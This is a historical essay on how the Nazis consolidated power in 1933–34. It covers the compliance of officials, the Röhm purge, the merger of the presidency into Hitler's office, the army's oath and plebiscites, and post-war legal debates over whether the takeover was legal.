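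Many lawyers also stood to gain from the purge of their Jewish colleagues. The Depression had cut their incomes, and universities were producing more graduates than the profession could absorb. Jarausch puts the number of Jewish lawyers affected at 3,030, about 16% of the profession, compared with less than 1% of teachers.

Other professions held out longer. The high-school teachers' association put Nazi sympathisers in charge but refused to merge with the much larger league of primary-school teachers, whom its members looked down on, and it lasted until 1936. The Association of German Engineers fought off a Nazi takeover in the spring of 1933 and kept some independence until 1937, partly because the government allowed more freedom in technical and economic matters. Their survival shows that an organisation could delay its absorption for years, although neither association was defending democracy.

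Self-coordination went well beyond the professions. The main federation of women's associations dissolved itself on 15 May. In July, Protestant voters gave the pro-Nazi German Christians large majorities in nearly all the regional churches. Luise Solmitz, a housewife and former teacher in Hamburg, wrote in her diary on 8 April that she felt extremely comfortable under the dictatorship. Her enthusiasm faded somewhat when her husband's Jewish origins began to matter. Rossol and Ziemann find that self-coordination came mainly from the Protestant middle classes and that without it the one-party state would have been slower and harder to establish.

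### How many people the takeover needed

The following figures show how many people the Nazis could call on in 1933 and how many they removed or detained. The party, SA and civil service figures are conventional estimates.

| Group | Number |
|---|---|
| Nazi party members | About 850,000 in January 1933, about 2.5 million by May |
| SA members | Roughly 400,000 to 500,000 in January 1933, more than 2 million a year later |
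| Prussian regular police | At least 50,000 |
| Prussian auxiliary police | 50,000 |
| Public officials in Germany | About 1.5 million |
| Officials dismissed | Roughly 1% to 2%, or 15,000 to 30,000 |
| People detained in 1933 | More than 80,000 |
| People killed or fatally injured in detention or attacks in 1933 | 500 to 1,000 |

The SA and the auxiliary police could occupy a town hall, but few of their members could run a tax office, a court or an insurance fund. Hitler needed the existing officials for that, and almost all of them stayed and carried out the new orders. After the March election, so many people, including many officials, joined the party that it closed admissions on 1 May.

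Although the average was low, the purge went deeper at the top. By the usual estimate, the law removed or transferred more than a quarter of senior officials in Prussia's interior administration, where Papen had already replaced many republicans in 1932. Dismissals could also be heavy in cities the left had governed. United Press Association's *The Nazi Sweep*, a Berlin cable of July 1933, reported that some of the city's twenty districts had dismissed 1,700 officials and 500 workmen as Jews, "Marxists" or pacifists. The dismissals also served as a warning to the officials who remained.

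### Why officials complied

Many historians attribute officials' cooperation to their political views. According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *The Role of Civil Servants*, many of the professionals whose help the Nazis needed were not convinced Nazis, but most civil servants were conservative, nationalistic and authoritarian. They could therefore support much of what the government did in 1933, especially its attack on the left.

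O'Byrne thinks historians have given these beliefs too much weight. Schlegelberger and Krohn were conservatives who disliked the republic, but they had served it for years. In October 1918 officials loyal to the Kaiser drafted the amendments that made his government answer to parliament, and some of them then helped write the Weimar constitution. O'Byrne concludes that ministries adapt to whoever governs, because salary, status and routine lead officials to do what the organisation needs to survive, whatever they believe.

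This better explains why officials stayed than why some of them drafted harsh measures so quickly. O'Byrne attributes the drafting to rivalry with Nazi organisations, which were taking over work that belonged to the ministries. A ministry could protect its authority by carrying out the same policy in a more orderly way. Krohn's works council law and the civil service law both fit this pattern. In both cases local Nazis broke the law first, and officials then legalised much of what those Nazis were doing to regain control.

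The comparison with 1918 is less conclusive than O'Byrne suggests. Officials who detested the Social Democrats may still have preferred them to a communist revolution, in which case their cooperation was partly ideological.

His other example, the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, is more revealing. Right-wing officers seized Berlin and promised the kind of authoritarian government many officials wanted, but senior civil servants refused to work for them. The putschists had no legal claim to office, the elected government had escaped and was still giving orders, and the unions had called a general strike. In 1933 officials took orders from a chancellor the president had appointed. Krohn wrote after the war that the change of government had followed the constitution and resembled many others he had seen, so he had no reason to leave. He was defending himself to the denazification authorities, but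 the events of 1920 suggest that the legal form mattered to men like him.

Fear also played a part, though its effect is hard to measure. Officials had to fill in questionnaires about their ancestry and political past, and anyone who lost his post during the Depression had little chance of finding another. Resigning carried different risks from refusing an order. An official who resigned usually lost his career rather than his life, but resignation alone changed little because a successor could do the work.

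### Refusals and what they achieved

Officials who refused to comply sometimes protected one person or delayed a measure. The pensions office in Chemnitz objected to dismissing Kurt Büttner, a clerk the Nazis classed as half-Jewish. The labour ministry supported the office, and they kept the case open from 1933 until August 1939, when Hitler's deputy allowed Büttner to stay as an exception.

Josef Hartinger, a Munich prosecutor, investigated the murders of prisoners at Dachau in the spring of 1933 and prepared charges against the camp's commandant and staff. Timothy Ryback tells the story in *Hitler's First Victims* (2014). The Bavarian authorities blocked the prosecution, but Himmler removed the commandant. Hartinger had used only ordinary criminal law, which the emergency decrees had not suspended, and the publicity of a trial could still worry Himmler. More prisoners died at Dachau later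 that year.

The labour ministry also objected to the interior ministry's use of the civil service law. Section 2 covered only officials appointed since November 1918, but the interior ministry wanted to use it to dismiss Communists appointed earlier. In July the cabinet added a section allowing all Communist officials to be dismissed, regardless of when they were appointed.

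## How Hitler took over the presidency and the army's oath in 1934

By early 1934 Hitler's government controlled the police, the states and the press, and his party was the only legal one. But President Hindenburg could still dismiss him, since the Enabling Act had left the president's rights formally untouched. The army still answered to Hindenburg as its supreme commander, and its generals could have enforced a dismissal. Hindenburg was 86, however, and fell seriously ill in April. The presidency would probably soon be vacant, and who filled it would depend largely on the army's attitude.

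### The army's quarrel with the SA

By then the SA had about twenty times as many men as the army. Many stormtroopers felt cheated because they had done the street fighting, but party officials had taken most of the vacant posts in town halls and district offices. Their chief of staff, Ernst Röhm, wanted to turn the SA into the people's army of the new state.

Little evidence about this plan survives from Röhm's own circle, so *Der 30. Juni 1934* (Krausnick, 1954) relies heavily on accounts from Röhm's opponents. According to defence minister Blomberg, Röhm claimed the whole of national defence for the SA. The regular army would train men and officers and hand them over to an SA militia, and the army's generals would stay on as advisers.

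Hitler sided with the army because he needed its professional officers to rearm Germany and had to keep Hindenburg's confidence and the generals' goodwill until the succession was settled. On 28 February 1934 he called army and SA leaders together in Berlin, where Blomberg and Röhm signed an agreement that the army would remain the only armed force. The SA would handle political education and preliminary military training and help guard the eastern border, all under army supervision. After the officers had left, Röhm reportedly mocked Hitler as an ignorant corporal and said the agreement did not bind the SA. Viktor Lutze, the SA leader who later succeeded Röhm, reported this to Hitler, who answered that they must let the matter ripen.

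Historians disagree about whether Hitler and the generals then struck a bargain. According to USHMM's *Law on the Head of State of the German Reich*, military leaders promised to support Hitler in exchange for a purge of the SA. Krausnick doubts the best-known version of this story, in which the two sides made a pact aboard the warship *Deutschland* in April. He thinks Blomberg and his closest aide, Walter von Reichenau, already wanted Hitler to succeed Hindenburg. On this view, Hitler did not need a bargain to win their support, but he could have lost it by favouring Röhm.

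### Preparations for the purge

In April Heinrich Himmler took over the Prussian secret police, the last state political police force outside his control. His deputy Reinhard Heydrich also ran the Nazi party's security service. Their men watched the SA and, in reports to Hitler, described Röhm's inspection tours as preparations for a coup.

Some conservatives saw an opportunity in the conflict. On 17 June Vice-Chancellor Papen gave a speech in Marburg, written by his adviser Edgar Jung, that openly criticised conditions under Nazi rule. Papen's staff apparently hoped that army officers would then act against the regime, but little evidence of their plan survives, and they missed their chance. The journalist William Shirer wrote that Hindenburg threatened that summer to dismiss Hitler and declare martial law unless Hitler ended the tension. If Shirer was right, the president's power of dismissal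 still seriously threatened Hitler, who removed the immediate reason for using it by destroying the SA leadership.

The army helped him do it by giving the SS weapons, barracks and transport. In the last days of June, its own units went on alert, and officers heard that the SA was about to attack them. The commander of Hitler's SS guard showed one officer a supposed SA death list headed by the army's commander, Werner von Fritsch, and General Ludwig Beck. In Silesia, General Ewald von Kleist talked to the local SA leader, Edmund Heines, and concluded that someone was inciting the army and the SA against each other. He flew to Berlin on 29 June to report this. According to Kleist, Reichenau replied that it might be true but it was now too late.

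The evidence that the SA was planning a coup is poor. Röhm was taking a cure at Bad Wiessee, a Bavarian spa, and the whole SA was due to go on leave for July. Heines had just sent half his armed guard on leave. The SA leaders were about to meet Hitler at Wiessee, far from their units, but a coup would have needed them in the main cities. Some SA men marched through Munich on the night of 29 June, but Krausnick thinks they were most probably reacting to the army's alert. He concludes that Hitler had decided weeks earlier to strike.

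### The killings of 30 June to 2 July

Hitler landed in Munich at about 4:30 a.m. on 30 June, drove to Wiessee and had Röhm and his companions arrested. At around ten, Joseph Goebbels gave Göring the code word to begin in Berlin. Over the next two days SS men and police shot people in their homes, in offices and prisons, and at Dachau, using lists Heydrich had compiled. None of the victims had a trial. Hans Frank, Bavaria's justice minister, tried to preserve some legal form by having the first prisoners questioned, but they insisted they were innocent, and Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess reprimanded Frank for the delay. Two SS officers from Dachau shot Röhm in his cell on 1 July after he refused to kill himself. Hitler called off the operation early the next morning. By then it was getting out of control, especially in Silesia, where subordinates were killing people on their own initiative.

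Many of the victims had nothing to do with the SA. SS men in plain clothes shot dead Schleicher, Hitler's predecessor as chancellor, and his wife at their home. They also murdered General Ferdinand von Bredow, who had been close to Schleicher. Papen was under house arrest, and the SS shot Edgar Jung and Herbert von Bose, the leading critic of the regime on Papen's staff. Other victims were the Catholic lay leader Erich Klausener and Gregor Strasser, the former Nazi leader whom Schleicher had courted in 1932. At Dachau the SS killed Gustav von Kahr, who had helped defeat Hitler's coup in 1923.

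Nobody has established how many people died. Hitler told the Reichstag on 13 July that the number was 77. Historians have identified about 85 to 90 victims by name, and some estimates of the total are 200 or more.

Goebbels announced that the government had foiled a "second revolution" planned by Röhm and Schleicher, as German History in Documents and Images' *Der Völkische Beobachter rechtfertigt die Säuberungsaktion nach dem sogenannten Röhm-Putsch* records. Krausnick found no proof of any link between the two men. On the afternoon of 30 June, an official of Goebbels's ministry had told foreign journalists that there was none. Soon afterwards the press received a statement, drafted by Reichenau, that the two men were linked and that Schleicher had resisted arrest.

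### The law of 3 July

On 3 July the cabinet passed a law whose single operative sentence declared that the measures taken on 30 June and 1 and 2 July to put down treasonous attacks were lawful as "Staatsnotwehr", or self-defence by the state. This protected the killers from prosecution. The law was retroactive, like the March 1933 law that the cabinet had used to have van der Lubbe executed.

The law did not list the victims or specify who would decide whether a particular killing had served to suppress treason. Defenders of Justice Minister Gürtner later argued that the law had merit because, by declaring certain acts lawful, it confirmed that all other killings remained crimes. Prosecutors in Silesia opened cases over shootings that the leadership had not ordered, but Hitler had the cases stopped, and Gürtner helped to do this in proper legal form.

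On 12 July Göring explained to senior prosecutors the government's view that the killings had been right in themselves and that no authority could claim a right to review them now that a law covered them. He added that the law and the Führer's will were one. Gürtner, who was present, thanked him. The next day Hitler told the Reichstag that in those hours he had been the German people's supreme judge, a claim that the jurist Carl Schmitt soon defended in print.

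Hitler received a telegram in Hindenburg's name thanking him for saving the country from danger. It is uncertain how much the sick president knew about the killings or whether he wrote the message himself. But Hindenburg did not dismiss Hitler, and nobody else had the legal power to do so.

### What the army gained and gave up

The SA never again threatened to replace the army, and the generals seem to have believed that the army's monopoly on arms was now safe. But as Krausnick points out, Hitler immediately promised the SS its own division-sized armed force with modern weapons. He also made the SS independent of the SA. The army had helped to replace a large, disorderly competitor with a smaller one that was much better organised and more closely tied to Hitler.

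In return, the army had accepted the murder of two of its own generals. Blomberg and Reichenau defended the killings to the officer corps, and to the public through interviews with foreign journalists. They could hardly have condemned the murders without explaining why the army had supplied the SS with weapons and transport. They were also less able to threaten Hitler with Hindenburg's authority, since they had supported Hitler in the gravest breach of law so far.

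The purge also broke up the only group of conservatives known to have been planning to use the president and the army against Hitler. The killings horrified many Germans, but Krausnick judged that most were relieved, because they remembered the SA's violence of 1933 and thought it was over.

### The succession

If a president died, the constitution originally had the chancellor stand in until voters elected a successor. In December 1932 the Reichstag amended this rule to give the role to the president of the supreme court instead. The Nazis had proposed the change to calm fears that Hitler would also gain the presidency if he became chancellor. It also kept the office from Schleicher, who was chancellor at the time.

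Erwin Bumke, a conservative judge, was president of the supreme court in the summer of 1934. Under the amended rule, he would have held Hindenburg's powers for some weeks, including command of the army and the right to dismiss the chancellor, until Germany held a presidential election.

On 1 August Hindenburg's doctors told Hitler that the president had less than a day to live. That evening the cabinet passed the Law on the Head of State of the German Reich, which was to take effect when Hindenburg died. It merged the president's office with the chancellor's, transferred the president's powers to "the Führer and Reich Chancellor Adolf Hitler", and let him name his own deputy. The cabinet relied on the Enabling Act, but that act protected the president's rights, so the law's legal basis was doubtful.

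The law, as reprinted by USHMM, has the names of Hitler and fourteen ministers under it. Seven of those ministers were among the eight conservatives who were supposed to restrain Hitler in the cabinet of January 1933; the eighth, Hugenberg, is missing. Papen's name comes second, though the SS had murdered two of his staff a month earlier.

Hindenburg died at nine in the morning on 2 August. Hitler announced that the title of Reich president belonged to Hindenburg forever and that he himself would be called Führer and Reich Chancellor. He also announced a referendum on the change. Bumke did not claim the office that the constitution gave him, and nobody challenged the change in court.

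If Bumke had taken over, he might not have used his powers against Hitler, and no rival could have campaigned freely in the presidential election. But the generals would have had a lawful commander other than Hitler, at least for a time, and would have had to decide openly whom to obey, which the merger let them avoid.

### The soldiers' oath

On the day Hindenburg died, Blomberg had soldiers throughout Germany swear a new oath. Under the republic, soldiers had sworn loyalty to the constitution, and since December 1933 they had sworn to serve their people and fatherland. Now they swore before God "unconditional obedience" to Adolf Hitler, by name, as leader of the German Reich and people and supreme commander of the armed forces.

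Blomberg introduced the new wording before any law required it. The cabinet passed such a law on 20 August, the day after the referendum, and The History Place dates compulsory loyalty oaths to that day. Officials also had to swear loyalty to Hitler by name. Krausnick thinks Blomberg introduced the army's oath in return for Hitler's purge of the SA.

An oath to uphold the constitution gave a soldier grounds, at least in theory, to refuse a chancellor who broke it. The new oath removed those grounds by binding him to Hitler personally, and it did not limit his obedience to lawful orders. After 1945 many officers said that the oath had kept them from acting against Hitler. This was partly an excuse, since the officers who joined the attempt to kill him in July 1944 had sworn it too. But the oath probably did have a real effect, because some of the conspirators had struggled with their consciences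 over breaking it.

### The plebiscite law and the votes of November 1933

Hitler based the referendum on a law that the cabinet had passed on 14 July 1933. The Weimar constitution already allowed the president to refer a law passed by the Reichstag to the voters, and a tenth of the electorate to propose a law. Voters could overturn a decision of the Reichstag only if a majority of the electorate took part, and a constitutional amendment proposed by citizens needed the approval of a majority of all registered voters.

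The new law let the cabinet ask the people whether they approved of a measure it planned. A simple majority of valid votes was enough, even for a change to the constitution. Otmar Jung's *Plebiszit und Diktatur* calls the new procedure an instrument of government. Jung notes that the vote no longer had to be about a law and that the rules for deciding the result were simpler. Citizens formally kept their old right to propose a vote but could no longer use it in practice.

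The law provided for votes on intended measures, but the cabinet first used it for a vote on something it had already done. Hitler withdrew Germany from the League of Nations in October 1933, and on 12 November the cabinet asked voters to endorse this policy. Officially, 95.1% did. The policy was popular well beyond the Nazi party because many Germans saw the League as part of the Versailles settlement.

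Germans also elected a new Reichstag that day, from a single list of Nazis and a few guests from the dissolved parties. Debus (2016), in *Parlamentswahl in der Diktatur*, notes that the ballot paper had no space for a "no". Anyone who opposed the list could only leave the paper unmarked, spoil it or stay at home. SA men guarded many polling stations and in some places went to fetch people who had not yet voted. With a turnout of 95.2%, the list received 92.1% of the votes cast. But Debus's calculations show wide differences between places:

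| Place | Invalid ballots, as a share of votes cast | Invalid ballots and non-voters, as a share of the electorate |
|---|---|---|
| Lübeck | 21.8% | 29.1% |
| Hamburg | 16.8% | 22.2% |
| Leipzig | 15.1% | 20.2% |
| Aachen | 14.4% | 19.4% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 12.2% |

In the rural district of Bomst in the east, only 0.5% of the electorate stayed away or cast an invalid ballot.

In the preamble to the January 1934 law that abolished the state parliaments, the government cited the two November votes as evidence that the German people had become an "inseparable inner unity" (*Law About the Reconstruction of the Empire*, translated by Tschentscher).

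### The referendum of 19 August 1934

The August referendum question first summarised the new law, which united the offices of president and chancellor and transferred Hindenburg's powers to Hitler. It then asked German men and women whether they approved of "the arrangement made in this law". Voters could not choose another president, and a majority of "no" votes would not have restored the separate presidency, because the law was already in force and did not mention a referendum.

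Support for Hitler had been relatively weak in Hamburg in November, so he gave his main campaign speech there on 17 August and had it broadcast throughout Germany. The next day Hindenburg's son Oskar said on the radio that his father had seen Hitler as his direct successor. But according to Shirer, Hindenburg had written to Hitler recommending a return to the monarchy. Hitler never published the letter, and nobody has found it.

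The official results were weaker than those of the League of Nations referendum nine months earlier:

| | 12 November 1933 | 19 August 1934 |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 96.3% | 95.7% |
| Yes | 40.63 million | 38.39 million |
| Yes, share of valid votes | 95.1% | 89.9% |
| Yes, share of registered voters | 89.9% | 84.3% |
| No | 2.10 million | 4.30 million |
| Invalid or blank | 0.76 million | 0.87 million |

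The number of "no" votes had doubled. More than seven million registered voters, nearly one in six, voted no, spoiled their ballots or stayed at home. Goebbels wrote in his diary that he had expected more support, and he blamed Catholic voters. In 1934, the American historian Sidney Fay pointed to the government's conflict with the churches, economic difficulties and the recent purge as reasons.

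### How much the results reveal about support

The vote was not free. Richard Evans describes SA men at polling stations and club members being marched to vote as a group. In some places officials removed the voting booths or hung signs saying that only traitors entered them. They also handed out ballots already marked "yes" and counted spoiled ballots and "no" ballots as approval. A few districts reported more votes than they had voters.

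Hedwig Richter and Ralph Jessen accept that there was terror and some fraud, but argue that manipulation did not fundamentally distort the results of Nazi votes, except in 1936. Ian Kershaw also thinks that the August result, even allowing for manipulation, reflected the support of a great majority. They may be right, but an accurate count would not show that voters meant what they marked. A press report on the November vote gave 1,024 "yes" and 12 "no" votes for the concentration camp at Brandenburg, an approval rate of almost 99%, which was higher than in the country as a whole.

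Regional differences are more informative than the national total. In August, about a fifth of votes in Hamburg and 18.5% in Berlin were "no", compared with only about 4% in East Prussia. Opposition was high in places where the left had been strong before 1933, such as the Berlin district of Wedding. Debus expected the same pattern for November 1933, with more refusals in industrial and Catholic areas, because the networks around the unions and the Church would not have disappeared within a few months. His examples fit this pattern, since Hamburg and Leipzig were industrial cities and Aachen was Catholic. If officials had simply invented the figures, they would have had little reason to reproduce the regional political differences that existed before 1933.

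These differences do not measure support precisely. In a village, neighbours and officials could easily tell who had voted no, so a result close to 100% may reflect how little secrecy there was. Nearly all the known fraud inflated the "yes" vote, so the "no" votes are best read as a minimum for opposition. The economy also seems to have made some difference. Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, whose study Debus cites, compared the November and August votes and found that the change in support was more favourable to the regime in areas where it was building motorways.

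Historians long neglected these votes, as Omland notes in *Unser aller ‚Ja' dem Führer!*, his study of the November vote in Schleswig-Holstein. A local study published by AKENS, a research group on Nazism in the region, argues that the votes are an underrated source on who opposed the regime.

### What the referendum was for

The referendum replaced the presidential election that the constitution required. Hitler had lost the last one, and his party had never won a majority in a national election with rival parties. After 19 August he could say that 38 million people had voted to approve his position. That claim helped him abroad, and at home with officials and soldiers who had doubts about the law of 1 August.

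The result also made opponents feel alone, because they could not tell how many others had voted yes out of fear. Victor Klemperer, a scholar from a Jewish family who kept a secret diary in Dresden, voted no, as did his wife. He guessed that a third of the "yes" voters had acted from fear, a third from intoxication and a third from both. He still concluded that "Hitler is the undisputed victor".

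## Was the takeover legal?

Hitler always insisted that he had come to power legally, and some lawyers who disliked him agreed. Heinrich Triepel, a constitutional lawyer, wrote of a "legal revolution" in a newspaper article of 2 April 1933, and after the war several colleagues still spoke of "formal" or "outer" legality. Others passionately denied that the takeover had been legal in any sense.

### The case for legality

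The best argument that the takeover was legal is that at each step the government could cite a power that the constitution or an earlier step had given it.

| Step | Authority the government relied on |
|---|---|
| Hitler's appointment, January 1933 | The president's power under Article 53 |
| Reichstag Fire Decree, February 1933 | The president's emergency powers under Article 48 |
| Commissioners in the states, March 1933 | Section 2 of the Reichstag Fire Decree |
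| Enabling Act, March 1933 | The Reichstag's power to amend the constitution under Article 76 |
| Ban on other parties, July 1933 | The Enabling Act |
| Law declaring the purge killings lawful, July 1934 | The Enabling Act |
| Merger of the presidency and chancellorship, August 1934 | The Enabling Act |
| Referendum, August 1934 | The plebiscite law of July 1933, itself passed under the Enabling Act |

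No German court struck down any of these steps at the time, so anyone who calls the takeover illegal has to show which step was unlawful and why. A step could have a formal defect, if the wrong people decided it or they followed the wrong procedure, or a substantive one, if its content went beyond what the law allowed. The last four steps depend on the Enabling Act, so most of the argument is about that act.

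### Defects in the vote on the Enabling Act

The new attendance rule was a blatant formal defect, because the Reichstag could not change a constitutional requirement through its rules of procedure. Schneider thinks the deputies abandoned the constitution when they adopted this rule, before they debated the act. Göring then left the Communists out of the count when he announced the result, although no law had yet cancelled their seats. But neither defect affected the outcome, because the vote met the requirements even on a correct count.

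The imprisonment of deputies is harder to excuse. Article 37 of the constitution required the Reichstag's consent for any detention that kept a deputy from his work, and it was not one of the seven articles the president could suspend under Article 48. Even the Nazi lawyer Hans Frank later called the exclusion of the Communists absolutely unconstitutional and purely revolutionary.

The breach was formal, but lawyers dispute whether it made the vote invalid. In January 1947 a French occupation court ruled that the parliament was unlawfully composed because the government had excluded 81 elected members. Schneider believes that most German lawyers in 1933 would have asked only whether two thirds of the members were present. A defender of the vote can add that the act would have passed even if every absent deputy had attended and voted no. But that is true only if the other deputies would have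 voted the same way had the government arrested nobody, which is doubtful.

Stormtroopers had also frightened the deputies, but Schneider thinks the Social Democrats' refusal proves the others could still decide freely. By that standard, almost any vote taken under threat would count as free as long as someone resisted.

The most serious formal defect in the Enabling Act's passage was in the Reichsrat, and Schneider noted in 1953 that nobody writing about the act had yet discussed it. In its Prussian ruling of October 1932, the constitutional court had barred Reich commissioners from casting a state's votes there, because the commissioners depended on the Reich government. Hindenburg's decree of 6 February 1933 nevertheless gave Papen the votes held by Prussia's government. The representatives of Bavaria and Baden protested, and Braun's deposed ministers returned to the court. Their case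 was still undecided when the Reichsrat approved the Enabling Act. The ministers gave up their offices four days later and did not pursue the case.

An amendment also needed two thirds of the Reichsrat, so 23 of its 66 votes could have defeated the act. Papen's representatives cast 13, and the commissioner in Saxony controlled another seven. Schneider lacked the documents to determine whether three more votes were irregular. They very probably were, because by then a commissioner was also running Bavaria, which was larger than Saxony. Against this, nobody knows how independent governments would have voted, and the remaining states also approved. But this was the only defect on which Germany's highest constitutional authority had already ruled, and it had ruled against the government.

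### Could the Reichstag give away so much?

Before 1933, lawyers argued about whether a constitutional amendment could abolish the constitution's basic structure. Carl Schmitt wrote in 1928 that Article 76 allowed parliament to replace particular provisions, provided that the constitution as a whole kept its identity. Gerhard Anschütz, who wrote the leading commentary, answered that nothing in the text supported such a limit. In his view, parliament could change anything with the required majority, including the republic and democracy. Richard Thoma, another prominent scholar, dismissed Schmitt's theory as wishful thinking.

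Most lawyers agreed with Anschütz, so the content of the Enabling Act was permissible by the standards of the time, and the objection to it is disputed at best. Thoma changed his mind after the war and wrote that the act would certainly be invalid if judged by the Weimar constitution.

Schmitt changed sides much sooner. On 1 April 1933 he explained the Enabling Act in a lawyers' journal article, reprinted in his *Gesammelte Schriften 1933–1936* (2021). He now noted that according to Anschütz the power of amendment had no limits, so he did not need to discuss the problem. He saw that the act went far beyond its predecessors because it created a new lawmaker alongside parliament, with the power to replace parts of the constitution permanently.

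Schmitt also based the act on the victory of the "national revolution" and on the state's right to act in an emergency. For the first, he relied on a 1920 supreme court ruling that a state's power does not depend on whether it was lawfully founded. He argued that if judges had accepted the revolution of 1918 on that ground, they had even more reason to accept this one. Having several grounds made his position hard to refute. A defender could answer procedural objections by saying that a revolution needed no procedure, and could cite Article 76 to officials who wanted no part in a revolution.

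### The two laws of 1934

Schmitt's article also contains the strongest argument against the later merger of offices. He read the act's protection of the Reichstag loosely and thought the cabinet could rewrite the election law and even replace the rule on votes of no confidence. But he thought the protection of the president's rights covered every constitutional provision then in force, including the command of the army and the power to dismiss the chancellor. On that reading, the law of 1 August 1934 was substantively defective because the cabinet had no authority to pass it.

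The August law transferred the president's rights to the chancellor, who had no reason to use the power to dismiss himself. This weakens the possible defence that the law preserved those rights. A stronger defence is that the Reichstag's law of January 1934 let the cabinet make new constitutional law and did not repeat the earlier limits. But the Reichstag that passed the January law had been elected from a single list, and the Reichsrat that approved it consisted of governments installed from Berlin. Papen later claimed that he had neither signed the August law nor helped to make it, but he had good reason to distance himself from it, so his word alone proves little.

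If the Enabling Act was valid, the law of 3 July 1934 was formally valid too. The Weimar constitution allowed parliament to grant amnesties by law, and the Enabling Act gave the cabinet parliament's power to legislate. But the law was defective in substance. An amnesty spares offenders from punishment, whereas this law declared that killings it did not specify, carried out without trial, had been lawful all along.

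Schmitt defended the purge in *The Führer Protects Justice*, published on 1 August 1934. Vagts (2012) translated it into English in *Carl Schmitt's Ultimate Emergency*. Schmitt argued that the killings had needed no law to make them legal, because Hitler had acted as the nation's supreme judge and his action "is not subject to law but is in itself the highest justice". In Schmitt's view, the law of 3 July only specified the period and the kind of acts that this justice covered. He held that killings Hitler had not authorised remained crimes, but that in doubtful cases the courts could not decide whether Hitler had authorised a killing.

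Vagts finds Schmitt's article ambiguous, because it sometimes treats the purge as a proper use of emergency powers and sometimes seems to regard law as irrelevant in Hitler's state. He also notes that Schmitt had worked with Schleicher, one of the victims, but was no longer in danger when he published it. In 1933 Schmitt still based Hitler's powers partly on the constitution, but by 1934 he treated Hitler as the source of law, and on that view nobody could say that Hitler had broken it.

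### How post-war courts treated the act

After 1945 the validity of the Enabling Act became a practical problem. Hitler's cabinet had passed 218 laws in 1933 alone, many on everyday matters, and if the act was void, all of them might be void too. The French court's ruling of 1947 was meant to bind German courts, so the higher court in Tübingen accepted that the act was unconstitutional, but it kept the laws in force by treating them as customary law. In 1952 West Germany's highest civil court left open whether the act had been legal under the Weimar constitution. It held that a successful revolution can create new law and quoted the same 1920 ruling that Schmitt had used.

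The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the Second Senate of 26 March 1957* arose from a dispute over a school law that the state of Lower Saxony had passed in 1954. The West German government thought the law incompatible with the concordat, the treaty that Hitler's government had signed with the Vatican in July 1933. The judges first had to decide whether the concordat was valid. The Reichstag had never approved it, and the government of 1933 had relied on the Enabling Act to do without that approval.

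The Federal Constitutional Court reasoned in three steps:

1. By the standards of the Weimar constitution, the Enabling Act was invalid. The judges stated this without explaining it, because they thought that those standards did not decide the matter.
2. The act was a step in a revolution that had put a new distribution of power in place of the old one. By September 1933 this order was working inside Germany, and other states had recognised it by signing treaties with it.
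3. Such an order can make valid law, but not everything it enacts is valid. A measure that violates the essence of law is not law. The court saw no such objection to the concordat.

The concordat was therefore still in force, but the federal government lost the case, because under West Germany's constitution only the states could legislate on schools. In *Der Konkordatsstreit der fünfziger Jahre*, Repgen (1990) calls the decision legally and logically problematic, though binding.

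The judgment spared West Germany from having to reopen twelve years of contracts, marriages and treaties. But it also meant that the takeover had legal force because it had succeeded, which is close to what Schmitt had said in April 1933. The main difference is that the court's third step tested the content of the new laws, which Schmitt's article did not do. Schneider had already objected to this kind of reasoning in 1953. He thought an upheaval creates law only if the people concerned freely accept that the new order ought to exist, and that the Reichstag's vote and Hindenburg's signature had probably been decisive in winning that acceptance.

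### Bracher, Evans and Fraenkel

Karl Dietrich Bracher treated the "legal revolution" as a tactic. In *Die nationalsozialistische Machtergreifung* (1960), written with Wolfgang Sauer and Gerhard Schulz, he argued that the Nazis used the phrase to reassure officials, officers and conservatives that the state would go on as before, while promising Hitler's followers a complete break. In his account, the legality was a pretence, but it worked because it confused and paralysed people who would have opposed an open coup.

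Richard Evans, in *The Coming of the Third Reich* (2003), puts more weight on the breaches of the law. He considers the Enabling Act invalid because Göring refused to count the Communist deputies and because the state governments represented in the Reichsrat had been overthrown by force. He adds that the stormtroopers' violence, on which the whole process depended, was plainly illegal. His objection about the Communist deputies is the weakest, since the Act would still have passed had they been counted, but the other two are hard to rebut.

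Ernst Fraenkel, a Social Democratic labour lawyer of Jewish origin, studied what happened to the law under Nazi rule. He could keep practising in Berlin because he had fought in the First World War, but he fled in 1938 and published *The Dual State* in the United States in 1941. *The Dual State* describes two systems operating side by side. In the "normative state", courts and offices applied statutes much as before, so a company could still enforce a contract or register a patent. In the "prerogative state", the political police and the party did whatever they thought necessary, without legal limits.

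The two systems were not equal, because the political authorities decided which cases were political. Ordinary law applied only as long as they did not intervene. For example, the police could keep van der Lubbe's co-defendants in custody after their acquittal. Fraenkel therefore regarded the Reichstag Fire Decree, rather than the Enabling Act, as the real constitution of Nazi Germany. His distinction explains how a judge could spend years deciding routine cases and believe he was still serving the law. The distinction fits the early years better than the war years, when the ordinary courts took a growing part in the terror.

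### Did "law is law" disarm German lawyers?

Gustav Radbruch, a legal philosopher and former Social Democratic justice minister, lost his university chair in 1933. In his 1946 essay *Statutory Lawlessness and Supra-Statutory Law*, he argued that legal positivism had left German lawyers defenceless against criminal statutes by teaching them that "law is law". Positivism holds that whether a rule is law depends on how it was made, not on whether it is just. Radbruch proposed that judges should apply even unjust statutes, for the sake of legal certainty, unless the injustice was intolerable. He also argued that a statute was not law at all if it did not even aim at justice, because it deliberately denied people equality.

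The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1958 that Radbruch had drawn the wrong lesson. Hart argued that a citizen can accept that a rule is law and still think it too wicked to obey. English positivists had held this view for more than a century without supporting tyranny.

Hart discussed a woman who had denounced her husband in 1944 for insulting Hitler. A court sentenced him to death, though he was sent to the front instead, and after the war the woman was tried for depriving him of his liberty. Hart thought that if she was punished, it should be under an openly retroactive statute, because that would make the conflict between two principles clear, whereas declaring the Nazi statute void would hide it. He later acknowledged that he had relied on a misleading report of the case, since the German court had not declared the statute void, but his argument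 did not depend on that detail.

The American Lon Fuller answered Hart in the same issue. He argued that law has moral requirements of its own. A government has to publish its rules, apply them to future rather than past conduct, and follow them itself. Nazi Germany violated these requirements so often that, in Fuller's view, much of what it called law hardly deserved the name. One of his examples was the law of 3 July 1934. Fuller also defended part of Radbruch's claim. He thought lawyers who asked only whether a rule had the right official source were badly prepared to notice when the whole system was decaying.

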